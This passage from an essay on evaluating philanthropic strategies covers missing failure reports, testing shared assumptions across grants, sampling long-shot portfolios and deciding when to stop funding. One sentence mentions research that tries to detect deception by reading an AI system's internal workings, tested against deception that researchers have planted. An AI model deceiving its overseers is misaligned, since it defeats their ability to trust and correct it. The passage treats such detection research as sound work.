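Published cases therefore cannot show how often strategies fail. Suppose a foundation runs 20 strategies and publishes reviews of only six, four successes and two failures. Depending on the other 14, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. A public list of every strategy, with the date of its planned review, would at least show which results were missing.

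### Reviewing a portfolio that expects failure

These methods work best when many grants depend on the same idea. All five CORAL cities relied on the assumption that after-school programmes raise school performance, so a careful check of the research could have exposed a weakness in the whole strategy before most of the money was spent. Similarly, a funder supporting 30 projects that try to detect deception by reading an AI system's internal workings could test whether the technique finds deception that researchers have planted.

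A portfolio of unrelated long shots has no single theory to test, and a random sample of its grants will probably miss the hits. If one grant in a portfolio of 100 is a hit and an evaluator studies ten chosen at random, she has a 90% chance of missing it. She should trace the causes of every claimed hit, then examine a random sample of the other grants for overlooked successes and harm.

Knowing when to stop is also hard. Walker warned funders to be suspicious when a struggling project asks for more time and money, while Teles and Schmitt warned that a cause may show no progress for decades before a sudden opening. A speculative funder can follow both warnings by deciding at the start which findings would end the strategy. If the funder expected nine out of ten projects to fail, ten failures may not be a reason to stop, but evidence against the assumption that all the projects share would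 be a reason.
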